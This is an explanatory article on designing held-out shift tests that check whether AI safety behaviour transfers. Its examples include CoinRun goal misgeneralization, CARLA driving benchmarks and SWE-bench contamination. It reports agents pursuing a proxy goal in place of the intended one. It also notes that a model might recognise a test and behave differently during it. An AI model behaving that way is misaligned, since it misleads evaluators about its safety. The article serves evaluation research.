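# Designing held-out test conditions that show whether AI safety behaviour transfers

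## What a held-out shift test is and the argument it rests on

A held-out shift test checks whether an AI system still behaves safely in conditions its developers did not prepare it for. A condition is one setting in which the system can run, such as a particular town, kind of weather, type of obstacle or type of request. The testers choose a condition, keep it out of both the system's training and the developers' decisions, then run the system in it and score what happens. For example, they might test a driving system in a town left out of its training, or test a language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests with a type of harmful request that its safety training never used. Such tests exist because training cannot cover every situation a system will encounter in use.

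The video game CoinRun provides a simple example. A character starts at the left end of a level and gets past monsters and other obstacles to collect a single coin. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on this game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn reward. The agents practised on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall, and only the coin earned reward. They learned to play well, but when the researchers moved the coin to a random reachable spot, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

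Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and put figures on it. Their agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels, which taken alone looks like a partial success. But the coin often lies on the way. A crude program that only moves right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50% of levels. Over 50,000 levels a gap of 3.63 points is too large to be sampling noise, so the trained agent does do something better than the crude program. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that it merely avoids more monsters, lava and dead ends, and they show a level in which it jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely while the coin sits in view behind it. Without the crude program for comparison, nobody could have read the 59% correctly. (Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident,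 so the two sets of scores do not line up.)

### Three senses of "unseen"

An agent can do well on CoinRun levels that were not in its training set and still fail on levels where the coin has been moved, although both sets of levels are "unseen". That word covers at least three situations, and *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) supplies most of the vocabulary for distinguishing them.

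The mildest shift is a new instance, drawn from the same generator and varying in the same ways as the training data. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019), which introduced CoinRun, shows that even this can be hard. Eight agents were trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, then all were tested on new levels from the same source. Agents with fewer than 4,000 training levels did much worse on the new levels than on the old ones, and the difference was still noticeable at 16,000. A pass on new instances therefore rules out memorisation of particular levels, but little else.

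A harder test gives a new value to a factor that did vary in training. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with friction and gravity. Suppose that in training friction ranges from 0.5 to 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity ranges from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 uses familiar values in an unfamiliar combination. A test with friction at 0.2 requires extrapolation beyond the training range. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) built this into six standard control tasks. One version of each task drew physical parameters from an interval around the default, and another drew them from the regions on either side of that interval. Their agents performed fairly well inside the interval and worse beyond it.

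The moved coin belongs to neither group. Its position relative to the end of the level was a frozen factor, meaning that training never varied it. The intended reward, R, is given for getting the coin, while an alternative reward, R′, would be given for reaching the right-hand end. On every training level the agent would receive both rewards together, so the best behaviour under R is also the best under R′, and more levels of the same kind could not teach the agent the difference. Which goal it learns then depends on which is easier to learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls a change that separates two such goals a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift", where the proxy is the stand-in goal.

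Even a failed test of this sort does not show what the system learned instead. The CoinRun agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues settled this by letting the agent walk through the end wall. It kept going all 114 times it reached the wall, so it was heading right.

Varying a factor slightly in training can make an agent stop relying on it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents went for the coin far more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that training with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. This does not always work. In a maze game where the target was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese move within a region around that corner, and the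 agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. The newer training methods in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* make the failure rarer but do not eliminate it. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether an agent's behaviour can be predicted from its training, using over 100 ways of training an agent and more than 250 unfamiliar environments for each.

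Current robot-control models also do worse when tests vary factors that are usually held fixed. Simulated benchmarks for robot arms commonly vary the look of objects and the layout of the scene but fix the physics. *RoboTwin-Phys* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model called Fast-WAM completed 91.88% of its tasks with nothing varied and 91.78% with look and layout varied. When 13 further attributes, including mass, friction and joint damping, were also varied, its success rate fell to 44.24%. Four other models scored between 31.60% and 39.60% in that last condition.

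Some of that drop may have little to do with physics. The 13 attributes include camera position, and *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), cites a benchmark in which camera changes alone cut one model's success from 95.3% to 16.8%. The higher scores also come from earlier public evaluations, while Zhang and colleagues ran the harder test themselves. But a model that loses a tenth of a point under one set of changes and nearly 48 points when another set is added is plainly not robust in general.

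### Data, conditions and shifts

The European Commission's *Article 3* text of the EU's AI Act defines three types of machine learning data by their use. Developers use training data to fit the system's learnable parameters. They use validation data to evaluate the trained system and tune settings that aren't learned, such as those of the learning process. They use testing data for an independent evaluation that confirms the expected performance. Because developers look at validation scores and act on them, a validation set is part of development even though it isn't used for training. A held-out condition has to stay out of both training and development.

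A distribution shift is a difference between a system's training conditions and its later conditions. Conditions from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and those from a different source are out-of-distribution. A held-out shift test must be both held out and shifted. An ordinary test set, such as a set of new CoinRun levels, is often held out but not shifted. A shifted condition is no longer held out if the developers check its scores every week.

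A shift can easily stop being held out, as happened when Armstrong and colleagues tested their remedy for the CoinRun failure. Before the final test, their improved agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, received one hint from a person about which goal was right, and trained for another 100,000 steps on such levels, using its own estimate of the reward. It then got the moved coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels. The levels were new, but moved coins were not new to the agent. The result is good evidence that the agent can adapt with very little help. The standard agent's 59.13% measures something different, which is behaviour with no preparation for moved coins.

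An environment family is a set of conditions that share a generator, a simulator or an author's recipe. Testing within one family can hide what its members have in common. Cobbe and colleagues describe earlier work by Justesen and others in which agents practised on computer-generated game levels and were then tested on levels designed by people. Their performance on those levels depended strongly on which generator had produced the practice levels. Kirk and colleagues also point out that when a generator takes only a seed, the tester cannot choose what varies. Langosco and colleagues, for example, had to alter the game itself to move the coin.

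### Safety behaviour and capability

A system can do badly in a shifted condition because it cannot do the task there, or because it does the task unsafely. Langosco and colleagues drew a similar distinction by counting two outcomes separately. An agent that died or got stuck counted as a capability failure. One that missed the coin but reached the end had kept its skill and pursued the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralization. A plain success rate merges these outcomes. It would record a missed coin both in one of Armstrong and colleagues' levels, where the agent stays at the left and never gets past the monsters, and in another, where it clears everything and ignores the coin.

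Langosco and colleagues argue that misdirected skill is more dangerous than incompetence, which causes only accidents, because a capable system can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. CoinRun cannot show this by itself, since nobody is harmed when an agent misses a coin. The game stands in for cases in which the neglected goal is a safety requirement.

Real systems therefore need two scores, one for whether the system did the task and one for whether it stayed within its safety limits. Gao and colleagues argue that task success alone does not establish safety, since a robot recorded as successfully washing a cup may have used excessive force. A safety score alone can also mislead, because a parked car hits nobody and a language model that answers nothing refuses every harmful request.

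The same problem affects the generalization gap, which is the score in familiar conditions minus the score in shifted ones. Fast-WAM scores 91.78 when look and layout vary and 44.24 when physics varies, a gap of 47.54 points. A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a system performs well, because, as Kirk and colleagues note, one that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. They recommend the gap as a supplement to the score. The gap is also more informative when the two conditions are otherwise alike, which is why the driving benchmark *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each altered route with an ordinary one at the same place.

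### Where separate test environments came from

Reinforcement learning researchers were late to separate training from testing. They usually trained and scored an agent in the same simulated environment. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) explains that a designer who can run a public simulator without limit can tune every choice about the learning method to the one environment that will later provide the score. The paper's extreme case is Mountain Car, a standard exercise whose best solution was well known, so a program that simply contains that solution will beat any program that has to learn.

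Whiteson and colleagues proposed scoring agents on many environments drawn from a stated distribution. For example, an agent must hold a helicopter steady in wind whose speed changes between trials, without being told the speed. In the open version of the scheme, the designer knows the distribution; in the secret version, the designer gets only a few sample environments and a trusted third party runs the test. They call a system well fitted if it suits its intended range of environments, even if it fails outside that range, and overfitted if it suits the evaluation at the expense of that range. "Overfitted" therefore has no meaning until someone specifies the intended range, and neither does a safety claim.

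The idea spread around 2018, as researchers in deep reinforcement learning ran into the same difficulty. One group split the levels of the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games into training and test sets, another used different modes of Atari games, and Cobbe and colleagues released CoinRun. Safety work of this kind had begun in 2017. Packer and colleagues describe a set of small grid worlds from that year, each designed to test a particular safety property. In one of these worlds, the obstacles were in different positions in training and test.

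### From a pass to a safety claim

When a system passes a held-out shift test, people want to conclude that it will also behave safely in other conditions it did not meet in training. That inference depends on six premises.

1. The condition differs from training in a way that matters, and a system can handle it safely. This fails if the change is cosmetic, or if no system could have coped.
2. The condition was not in the training data. Contamination, the presence of test material or close variants of it in that data, defeats this premise.
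3. Scores on the condition did not guide development. This fails when developers choose between versions of the system by looking at those scores.
4. The condition was new to the people who built the system and the test. This fails when both groups work from the same list of known dangers, so that the builders have prepared for a test they never saw.
5. The system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. This fails if a model can recognise a test and acts differently in one.
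6. The conditions tested are numerous and varied enough to support the wider claim. This fails when a hundred conditions are a hundred versions of one.

Zhang and colleagues took two steps to secure half of the first premise in their robot benchmark. Before testing a model in a physical setting, they run a planning program on the task and discard the setting if the planner fails. They also narrow the ranges for nine delicate tasks, because the full range could, for example, have put a slender hammer's centre of mass outside the hammer. The planner filter is slightly wrong for a safety test because it keeps only settings in which the task can succeed. A safety test should also include conditions where the safe response is to stop or decline the request, even when no planner could complete the task.

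The premise about scores is easy to confuse with the premise about novelty. Keeping scores secret would not stop the Mountain Car program, because its designer knew the answer beforehand and needed no feedback from the final test.

Testing changes one at a time can mislead, because a system could pass every single-factor test and still fail on an ordinary day when two factors change at once. Gao and colleagues describe a suite of 20 robot tasks with 14 factors that the tester can alter. Across five models, success fell by 30–50% relative to the unaltered tasks, and by at least 75% when several factors changed together.

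Interpreting a failure requires fewer assumptions than interpreting a pass. Contamination, selection and foreknowledge all tend to raise scores, so unsafe behaviour still counts as a failure when they are present, provided that a safe response existed. A pass supports the safety claim only if all six premises are true, although the claim itself may be true even if one of them is false.

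## Choosing and isolating the shift in driving simulators

Driving simulators are good for examining the first premise, that the shift matters and a system can handle it safely, because a tester can change one thing and rerun the same stretch of road. Much of this research uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving.

### What changes in a new town

Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) introduced the *CARLA* simulator with two towns. They trained driving systems in Town 1, which has 2.9 km of road, and tested them in Town 2, which has 1.4 km. They also split the weather, training on clear days, clear sunsets, daytime rain and the time just after rain, and testing on cloudy days and soft rain at sunset. Crossing the two splits gave four conditions.

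The table shows the percentage of trips on which two of their systems reached the destination in time. The modular pipeline has separate programs for perception, planning and control. The imitation system is a single network trained on about 14 hours of human driving. On the "straight" task the destination lay directly ahead, and on the "navigation" task it could be anywhere in town. Neither task included other traffic.

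| Task and system | Familiar town and weather | New weather | New town | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, modular pipeline | 98 | 100 | 92 | 50 |
| Straight, imitation | 95 | 98 | 97 | 80 |
| Navigation, modular pipeline | 80 | 94 | 24 | 47 |
| Navigation, imitation | 86 | 84 | 40 | 44 |

New weather did little harm, but the new town cut success on the navigation task by more than half, even though trips there were shorter (360 m on average, compared with 770 m in Town 1). Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute the difference to the training, which included several kinds of weather but only one town. The town was therefore a frozen factor, like the coin's position in CoinRun.

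A collision did not end a trip, so these percentages do not measure safety. On a harder version of the navigation task, with cars and pedestrians, the modular pipeline drove 18.9 km between pedestrian collisions in familiar conditions and 1.4 km in the new town.

A new CARLA town has new streets and junctions, and it can also look different. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017), which used Town 2 only for testing, notes that the two towns differ in visual style. But both towns draw on the same library of vehicles and pedestrians, and the same simple program drives the other cars, keeping them in lane and stopping them at traffic lights. The two towns therefore belong to one environment family, and a system can pass in Town 2 without ever having encountered an animal on the road or a car parked at an odd angle.

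New towns also differ in difficulty. *CORAL* (2026) describes a system that learned to drive in CARLA's Town05 and then made 100 trips in each of seven other towns. Its success rate was 99% in Town05, 98% in Town06 and 68% in Town04, where its collision rate was 25%. A tester who had picked only Town06 would have found almost no gap.

In the same results, the system ran 71 of the 176 red lights it encountered in its training town, while still completing 99% of its trips. No choice of test town could show whether stopping at red lights generalizes, because the system had not learned to stop at them reliably.

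### Splitting by drive or by street

A test set drawn from recorded driving data can also be new by one measure and familiar by another. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja et al., 2023) examines nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two widely used collections of recordings from real cars. Both keep whole drives together, so that frames from one drive don't end up in both the training and test sets. That makes sense for detecting other vehicles, since the traffic on a street changes between visits. It makes much less sense for online mapping, in which a system has to draw the lane dividers, road edges and crossings around the car from its sensors alone, because the road is the same on every visit.

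In nuScenes, 85.5% of test samples lay within 5 m of a training sample, compared with 41.9% in Argoverse 2. Lilja and colleagues re-split both datasets by location, which cut these shares to 1.1% and zero, and retrained the leading methods. On nuScenes, the accuracy score of the best camera-based method, MapTRv2, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100. On Argoverse 2, which covers a larger area, its score fell from 65.3 to 55.2.

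Harder streets in the new test set could explain part of such a fall, but two other findings suggest that the models memorised roads. One method trained on the original split drew a side road that was not visible in any of its camera images. When the researchers trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points under the original split and by at most 0.7 under the geographic one. The extra frames improved its recall of streets it had already seen, with almost no gain on new ones.

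The ranking of the methods hardly changed, so the flawed split was often good enough for choosing between two methods. But a safety claim depends on the absolute level of performance, which was wrong by more than 46 points in the worst case. Some design lessons also changed. Training the system to estimate depth had looked clearly useful on nuScenes, but it no longer gave a significant improvement there.

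The right unit for a split depends on where the system will operate. A car that will only drive on streets in its training data could reasonably be tested on those streets. Testing a claim about unfamiliar streets requires a split by street, and testing a claim about new cities requires holding out whole cities. Lilja and colleagues also built a split by city for Argoverse 2, and MapTRv2's average score fell further, to 45.5.

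### Matched pairs in Fail2Drive

Holding out a town or city changes many things at once, so a failure there is hard to explain. *Fail2Drive*, which Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz released in April 2026, changes single elements of a scene instead. Its 200 routes average 219 m and form 100 pairs, all in Town 13, a large CARLA map. The routes in each pair share a location, road geometry, starting positions, traffic and destination, but one presents a standard CARLA situation and the other adds a targeted change from one of 17 new scenario classes. Because the routes are so short, a tester can usually trace a failure to that change.

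The driving score (DS) measures progress along the route and goes down with every infraction, while the success rate (SR) is the percentage of routes completed without infractions. The benchmark combines the two using their harmonic mean, 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR), which stays closer to the lower score.

PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that gets object positions directly from the simulator, had a driving score of 87.8 and a success rate of 85.0% on the familiar routes, for a harmonic mean of 86.4. On the shifted routes it had 73.3 and 58.0%, for a harmonic mean of 64.8. The generalization gap is 86.4 − 64.8 = 21.6 points. Gerstenecker and colleagues report the gap as a percentage change from the familiar-route score, which is −25.0% for PlanT 2.0. *BLUE* (2026), a paper on another driving model, gives the full formula as 100 × (shifted − familiar) / familiar.

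TransFuser++, which drives from cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), scored lower than PlanT 2.0 in familiar conditions, at 80.8, but higher under the shift, at 67.5. Anyone choosing between them by their familiar scores would have picked the system that did worse under the shift. Across the seven learned models in the study, the harmonic mean fell by 16.3% on average and the success rate by 22.8%.

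The results behind these averages differ widely between kinds of change. The next table covers the four models that drove reliably on the familiar routes. Its figure for irrelevant objects is the average of the four published changes, one of which was an improvement.

| What the shifted route requires | Example | Average fall in harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring something irrelevant | Roadworks beside the lane | 4.4% |
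| Slowing or stopping for an unfamiliar object | An animal crossing the road | 7.2% |
| Steering around an unfamiliar object | A car parked at an odd angle | 33.6% |
| Behaviour rarely shown in training | Waiting at a fully blocked road | 53.6% |

The same models would have had a worse overall average on a benchmark with more blocked roads and fewer roadside distractions. Because the average depends partly on the mix of routes, a safety claim should rest on the categories that matter for the intended use.

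The clearest evidence comes from pairs of scenarios in which the correct behaviour stays the same. CARLA's standard roadworks have a large warning sign and a row of cones. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left the sign, PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero. When they removed the sign, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33.15 to zero. The lane was still blocked, so the models had been responding to the usual markers of an obstruction rather than to the obstruction itself.

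The most striking failures occurred when a wall blocked the road. In four cases out of five, the wall carried a full-size picture of a road. The car should stop and wait, but every model's score fell from around 100 to zero. SimLingo, which drives from a single front camera, adjusted its planned path to follow the road in the picture and identified a vehicle there. TransFuser++ also failed, although it has lidar, which measures distance and should be unaffected by a printed image.

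The pairs can't show that the picture caused all of these failures. PlanT 2.0 has no camera, so the picture could not have affected it. The familiar partner of each wall route is an ordinary drive with no obstacle, so the object, its appearance and the required behaviour (stopping instead of driving on) all change at once. To isolate the effect of the picture, a tester would compare a plain wall with a printed one at the same spot.

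Routes with pedestrians walking along the lane and routes with a fully blocked road are also paired with clear roads, so three of the four scenario classes in the worst category compare an easy task with a harder one. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes each pair as the same hazard with different objects and layouts. That is true of the animals, which are paired with familiar routes where pedestrians cross, but not of the walls. The 53.6% fall is still strong evidence that the models don't stop when they should, but it is weaker evidence that unfamiliarity is the cause, because nobody measured how they would handle a familiar version of the same task.

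*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) also uses pairs, but to compare a driving model's response to a scene with the hazard visible and with the hazard removed. On its scale of hazard sensitivity, which runs from −1 to 1, human driving scored 0.57 and six driving models scored between 0.00 and 0.10. This comparison reveals when a model avoids a pedestrian only because it happens to drive slowly. Fail2Drive's comparison can miss this, because such a model might avoid the pedestrian on both the familiar and the shifted route without responding to the pedestrian on either.

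### When a lower score is not less safe

Even a well-matched pair can mislead if the score measures the wrong behaviour. When Gerstenecker and colleagues partly covered stop signs with snow or stickers, SimLingo's rate of stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33%. SimLingo still recognised the signs, but it stopped further back from the line, which CARLA penalises.

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues found a larger example when they added a safety guard to TFv6, a recent driving model. The guard checks each command against five explicit rules, on matters such as stopping distance and red lights, and substitutes the nearest permitted command if the original breaks one. On the shifted routes, pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed parts of the scene fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. The success rate rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. However, the driving score rose only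 from 79.5 to 80.0, because the guarded car was slower and timed out more often, and the score penalises a stalled trip in much the same way as a crash.

The guard also shrank the generalization gap, from 18.4% to 9.8%. Some of the reduction came from a drop in the harmonic mean on familiar routes, from 91.7 to 89.4, but most came from a rise on the shifted routes, from 74.8 to 80.6. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues suggest that benchmarks should treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. This is clearly right for a safety claim, because a tester who reports only the driving score would see almost no benefit from a guard that halved pedestrian collisions.

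### What a rule-based expert can prove

To check that a safe response was possible, Gerstenecker and colleagues extended PDM-Lite, a driving program built from hand-written rules, to handle the new scenarios. It completed 97.0% of the familiar routes and 95.3% of the shifted ones, so nearly all the shifted routes are solvable.

The check works even on routes where the right response is to stop. In the blocked-road and wall scenarios, the simulator removes the obstacle after 60 seconds, so a car that waits can still finish. This avoids the weakness noted earlier in the robot benchmark's planner filter, but it makes the scenarios less realistic. A real wall would stay in place, and the driver would have to decide what to do after stopping.

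The expert gets the true state of the scene from the simulator, so its success shows that a safe manoeuvre exists but not that a car could find it with its own sensors. This hardly matters for most of the scenarios, since an obstacle such as a pile of debris is plainly visible, but it matters a good deal when a car with one camera faces a picture wall. A better check would be whether a person driving from the same camera images, or any camera-only system, can stop.

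The other limit is that the programmers extended the expert's rules specifically to cover these scenarios, so the conditions were never held out for this program. Its gap of just 1.7%, compared with 25.0% for PlanT 2.0, is therefore not evidence that hand-written rules are better than learning. The expert's score is an upper bound for the other systems, but it doesn't show how the expert would cope with an eighteenth class of scenario.

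### A rule that rests on trust

Fail2Drive's rules forbid developers to train or fine-tune a model on its routes, scenario definitions or assets, but all of these are public, as are tools for making more. General pretraining on outside data is allowed because Gerstenecker and colleagues consider it impractical to trace what such data contain. Developers run the test themselves and submit their scores to a public leaderboard. The benchmark can serve as a held-out test if developers follow the rules, but readers of the leaderboard cannot confirm that they did.

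Honest developers may also disagree about what counts as training. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that coordinates existing driving models with hand-coded skills, such as passing an obstacle or merging into traffic. AI coding agents studied records of the system's runs, including runs on the Fail2Drive benchmark, and revised the code. The weights of the driving models never changed, but the system as a whole learned from the benchmark through these revisions.

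Huang and colleagues disclose this and report the stages separately. The driving model AutoMoT succeeded on 64% of routes without the software, averaged over familiar and shifted routes. It succeeded on 82% with the version of the software that they froze before any work on Fail2Drive, and on 89% with the revised version. Only the 82% measures how well the software copes with conditions its developers had not used, and it would be missing from a leaderboard that showed just the final figure.

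The driving score on Fail2Drive routes kept out of the revision process rose from 79.46 for AutoMoT alone to 91.75 for the final system. This is better evidence than a score on the routes used for revision, but the unit of the split matters, as it did with streets. Other routes from the same scenario class may already have shaped the code. A stricter test would leave out whole classes.

### Fixing everything except the town

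In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) returned to the older idea of testing in a new town but controlled more of the other conditions. They trained in Town05 and Town06 and tested in Town03 and Town04, using six fixed routes per town, always at clear noon and with no other vehicles. They trained every method five times with different random seeds and chose which version to test using only its success in the training towns.

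With weather and traffic fixed, their best method reached the goal on 36.6% of trips in Town03 and 85.6% in Town04, both new towns. *CORAL* found the reverse order, with its system managing 94% in Town03 and 68% in Town04. The two studies used different routes, sensors and training towns, so the results don't conflict. Together they show that a town's difficulty depends on the route through it and on what the system learned beforehand.

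Because weather and traffic were fixed, they cannot explain the failures in Town03. But a town combines junction shapes, lane layouts and scenery, and the design cannot show which of these caused the failures. The design also leaves much of driving untested. Khanzada and Kwon therefore claim only to compare training methods on fixed routes.

One discarded variant avoided collisions much as a parked car would. In Town03 it averaged 0.91 km/h, had no collisions and never reached a goal. It would have tied for first place in a ranking based only on collisions.

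### Re-splitting recordings by risk

A third design needs no simulator. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) divides about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes from Waymo's open motion dataset in new ways. One function gives each scene a value, and a second decides which values go into the test set. In the split most relevant to safety, the value measures how critical the scene is for the car that recorded it, for instance because several other vehicles are about to cross its path. The riskiest 15% of scenes form the test set, and models train and validate on the rest.

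The models in this study predict where road users will go but do not drive, so a "collision" means a predicted path comes within 0.25 m of the path another road user actually took. In the control, which used a uniform random split, average scores changed by only about 1% between validation and test. When the riskiest scenes were held out, the average error in the predicted end point rose by 10.9% and the collision rate by 25.6%.

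A shift that reduces accuracy doesn't necessarily reduce safety. In a different split by the same team, which held out unusual road layouts, the end-point error rose by 13.0% while the collision rate fell by 5.4%. The held-out layouts were mostly long, straight corridors, which were less dangerous because vehicles interact less there.

Holding out the riskiest scenes makes the test relevant to safety, but it mixes unfamiliarity with difficulty. Risky scenes are likely to produce more collisions even for a model that has trained on many of them. This may help explain why the collision rate rose by 8.0% for a simple baseline that gets no map and no information about other road users, and so could not have misread other vehicles' behaviour. To separate the two effects, a tester could train one model with risky scenes and one without, then compare both on the same held-out risky scenes. Navarro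 and colleagues also trained each model only once per split, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of the smaller changes.

Relative changes are a poor guide to risk in this study too. When the models moved to the risky scenes, the collision rate of a small model called AutoBot rose by 44.7%, from 2.2% to 3.2%, while that of the larger Wayformer rose by 26.9%, from 5.2% to 6.6%. AutoBot was still the safer model despite its larger relative increase.

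Recordings show traffic produced by real people, whereas Fail2Drive's results come from a simulator with limited fidelity. But a tester can hold out only what somebody happened to record, and nobody in the recording reacts to what the model predicts. Testers still need a simulator or a test track to stage an animal in the road or check whether a car stops for it.

### One change or several

Changing one factor at a time makes a failure easy to interpret, but the original CARLA results show that the effects of single changes can be a poor guide to their combined effect. On the straight task, the modular pipeline succeeded on 92% of trips in the new town and 100% in the new weather. With both changes it succeeded on 50%, though adding the two separate effects would have predicted more than 90%. Dosovitskiy and colleagues explain that the pipeline's perception failed systematically under complex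 weather in the new environment, and that the planner and controller have no usable input once perception fails.

Adding a second shift can also raise performance. On the navigation task, the same pipeline scored 24% in the new town under familiar weather but 47% there under new weather, because its perception happened to work better in the test weathers. A tester who knew only the single-factor results would have underestimated the pipeline on navigation and overestimated it on the other task.

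Short routes have a similar limitation. AutoMoT had a driving score of 89.7 on one set of short routes and 25 on Longest6, a set of 36 much longer routes that Huang and colleagues kept out of development. The drop is partly because each infraction lowers the score and longer routes allow more infractions. But passengers take whole trips, and a system that handles each hazard well in isolation can still come out of one badly placed for the next. One hazard can also follow another, as in the 2023 accident in which another car struck a pedestrian before a Cruise robotaxi dragged them.

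Testers can keep some of the clarity of single-change tests by running all four combinations, as the 2017 study did: neither change, each change alone, and both together. Fail2Drive's 17 scenario classes already allow 136 different pairs, before anyone varies the weather or the town, so testers have to choose. The pipeline's failure suggests starting with pairs of changes that strain the same part of the system, rather than pairs picked at random. For example, glare and an unfamiliar obstacle both make perception harder, while a blocked lane and an impatient driver behind both make planning harder.

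## When the test condition was already in the training data

A tester learns little from a well-chosen shift if the system has already trained on it. The second premise of a held-out shift test is therefore that the training data did not include the condition or close variants of it. This is fairly easy to arrange in a driving simulator, because the developers know which towns they trained in. Language and image models train on more text and pictures from the web than anyone could review, so their developers often cannot tell whether a test condition was in the training data.

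### Four kinds of exposure

The most direct kind of exposure is an exact copy of the test in the training data. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, is a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in a public Python project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identifier of one task, reproduced details of the task's description and of the human programmer's fix, including line numbers.

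A paraphrase keeps the content of a test item but changes its wording or order, for example by translating a question or rearranging its multiple-choice options. A search for identical text will miss the paraphrase, but a model can still learn the answer from it.

Published text can reveal what a test requires even if it contains none of the test. One SWE-bench task can be passed only by adding a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task statement does not explicitly require. While working on the task, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter might have been added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the web framework the task involves. OpenAI concludes that the model had information from Django's release notes, which are written for ordinary users and are unrelated to the benchmark.

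The loosest kind of exposure is training on the same type of situation. For example, a model may have trained on other harmful requests disguised in the same way as those in the test.

Exposure is legitimate coverage if the system will have had the same preparation for everything the safety claim covers, and a leak if not. The Django release notes are a leak, because a model asked to fix a new bug next month will have no notes describing the fix. Training on the same type of situation can be either, depending on the safety claim. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests written in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and then tests it on new ROT13 requests. This fairly tests whether the model refuses harmful ROT13 requests, but not whether it refuses harmful requests in disguises that were absent from its training, even though every test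 item is new. Anthropic's training on evaluation-like scenarios raises the same question about what a test shows.

Even when the training data contains an exact copy of the test condition, that can be because the data covers the conditions the system will meet in use, as with a car that will only ever drive on streets in its training data. Training on every known danger probably makes systems safer, so developers have good reason to do it, but it leaves them with fewer conditions for testing whether safe behaviour transfers.

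### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

SWE-bench Verified measures programming ability, not safety, but its contamination is unusually well documented. A model gets a problem report and the code as it was before the fix. It passes if its changes satisfy hidden tests, which check that the problem is fixed and that nothing else has broken.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. One reason was that many of the hidden tests were wrong. Engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that was missing from the task description, while others checked for features that the description did not include.

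The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach as it went. GPT-5 had been given the correct fix, so a second model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but did not report how many of the 500 tasks were affected.

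Scores kept rising. On 1 September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard had Claude Opus 5 in first place with 97.00% and two other models above 96%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which OpenAI describes as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. A score of 97% means 485 tasks solved and 15 failed, so Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least about 67 of the flawed ones. The score alone doesn't show whether it remembered the fixes, had become good at guessing unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or passed because some of the flawed tasks were easier than the auditors thought.

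A model can also find the answer during the test itself. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" and explains that it cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history, because that history contains the human solution. These steps prevent cheating during the test but don't affect what a model already learned in training.

SWE-bench Pro shows that a benchmark can be fairly free of contamination and still be a poor measure. OpenAI initially recommended it as a replacement. OpenAI's questioning method found fewer and milder signs of contamination in it, and no model recited a complete fix. But OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, on 8 July 2026 according to Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026). OpenAI now estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, again because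 of problems such as overly strict tests and missing instructions. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### How testers look for contamination

The simplest check is to search the training data for text that also appears in the test, usually by looking for shared runs of several words. Only someone with access to the training data can do this, and most developers keep theirs private. The search also misses paraphrases, translations and descriptions such as the Django release notes.

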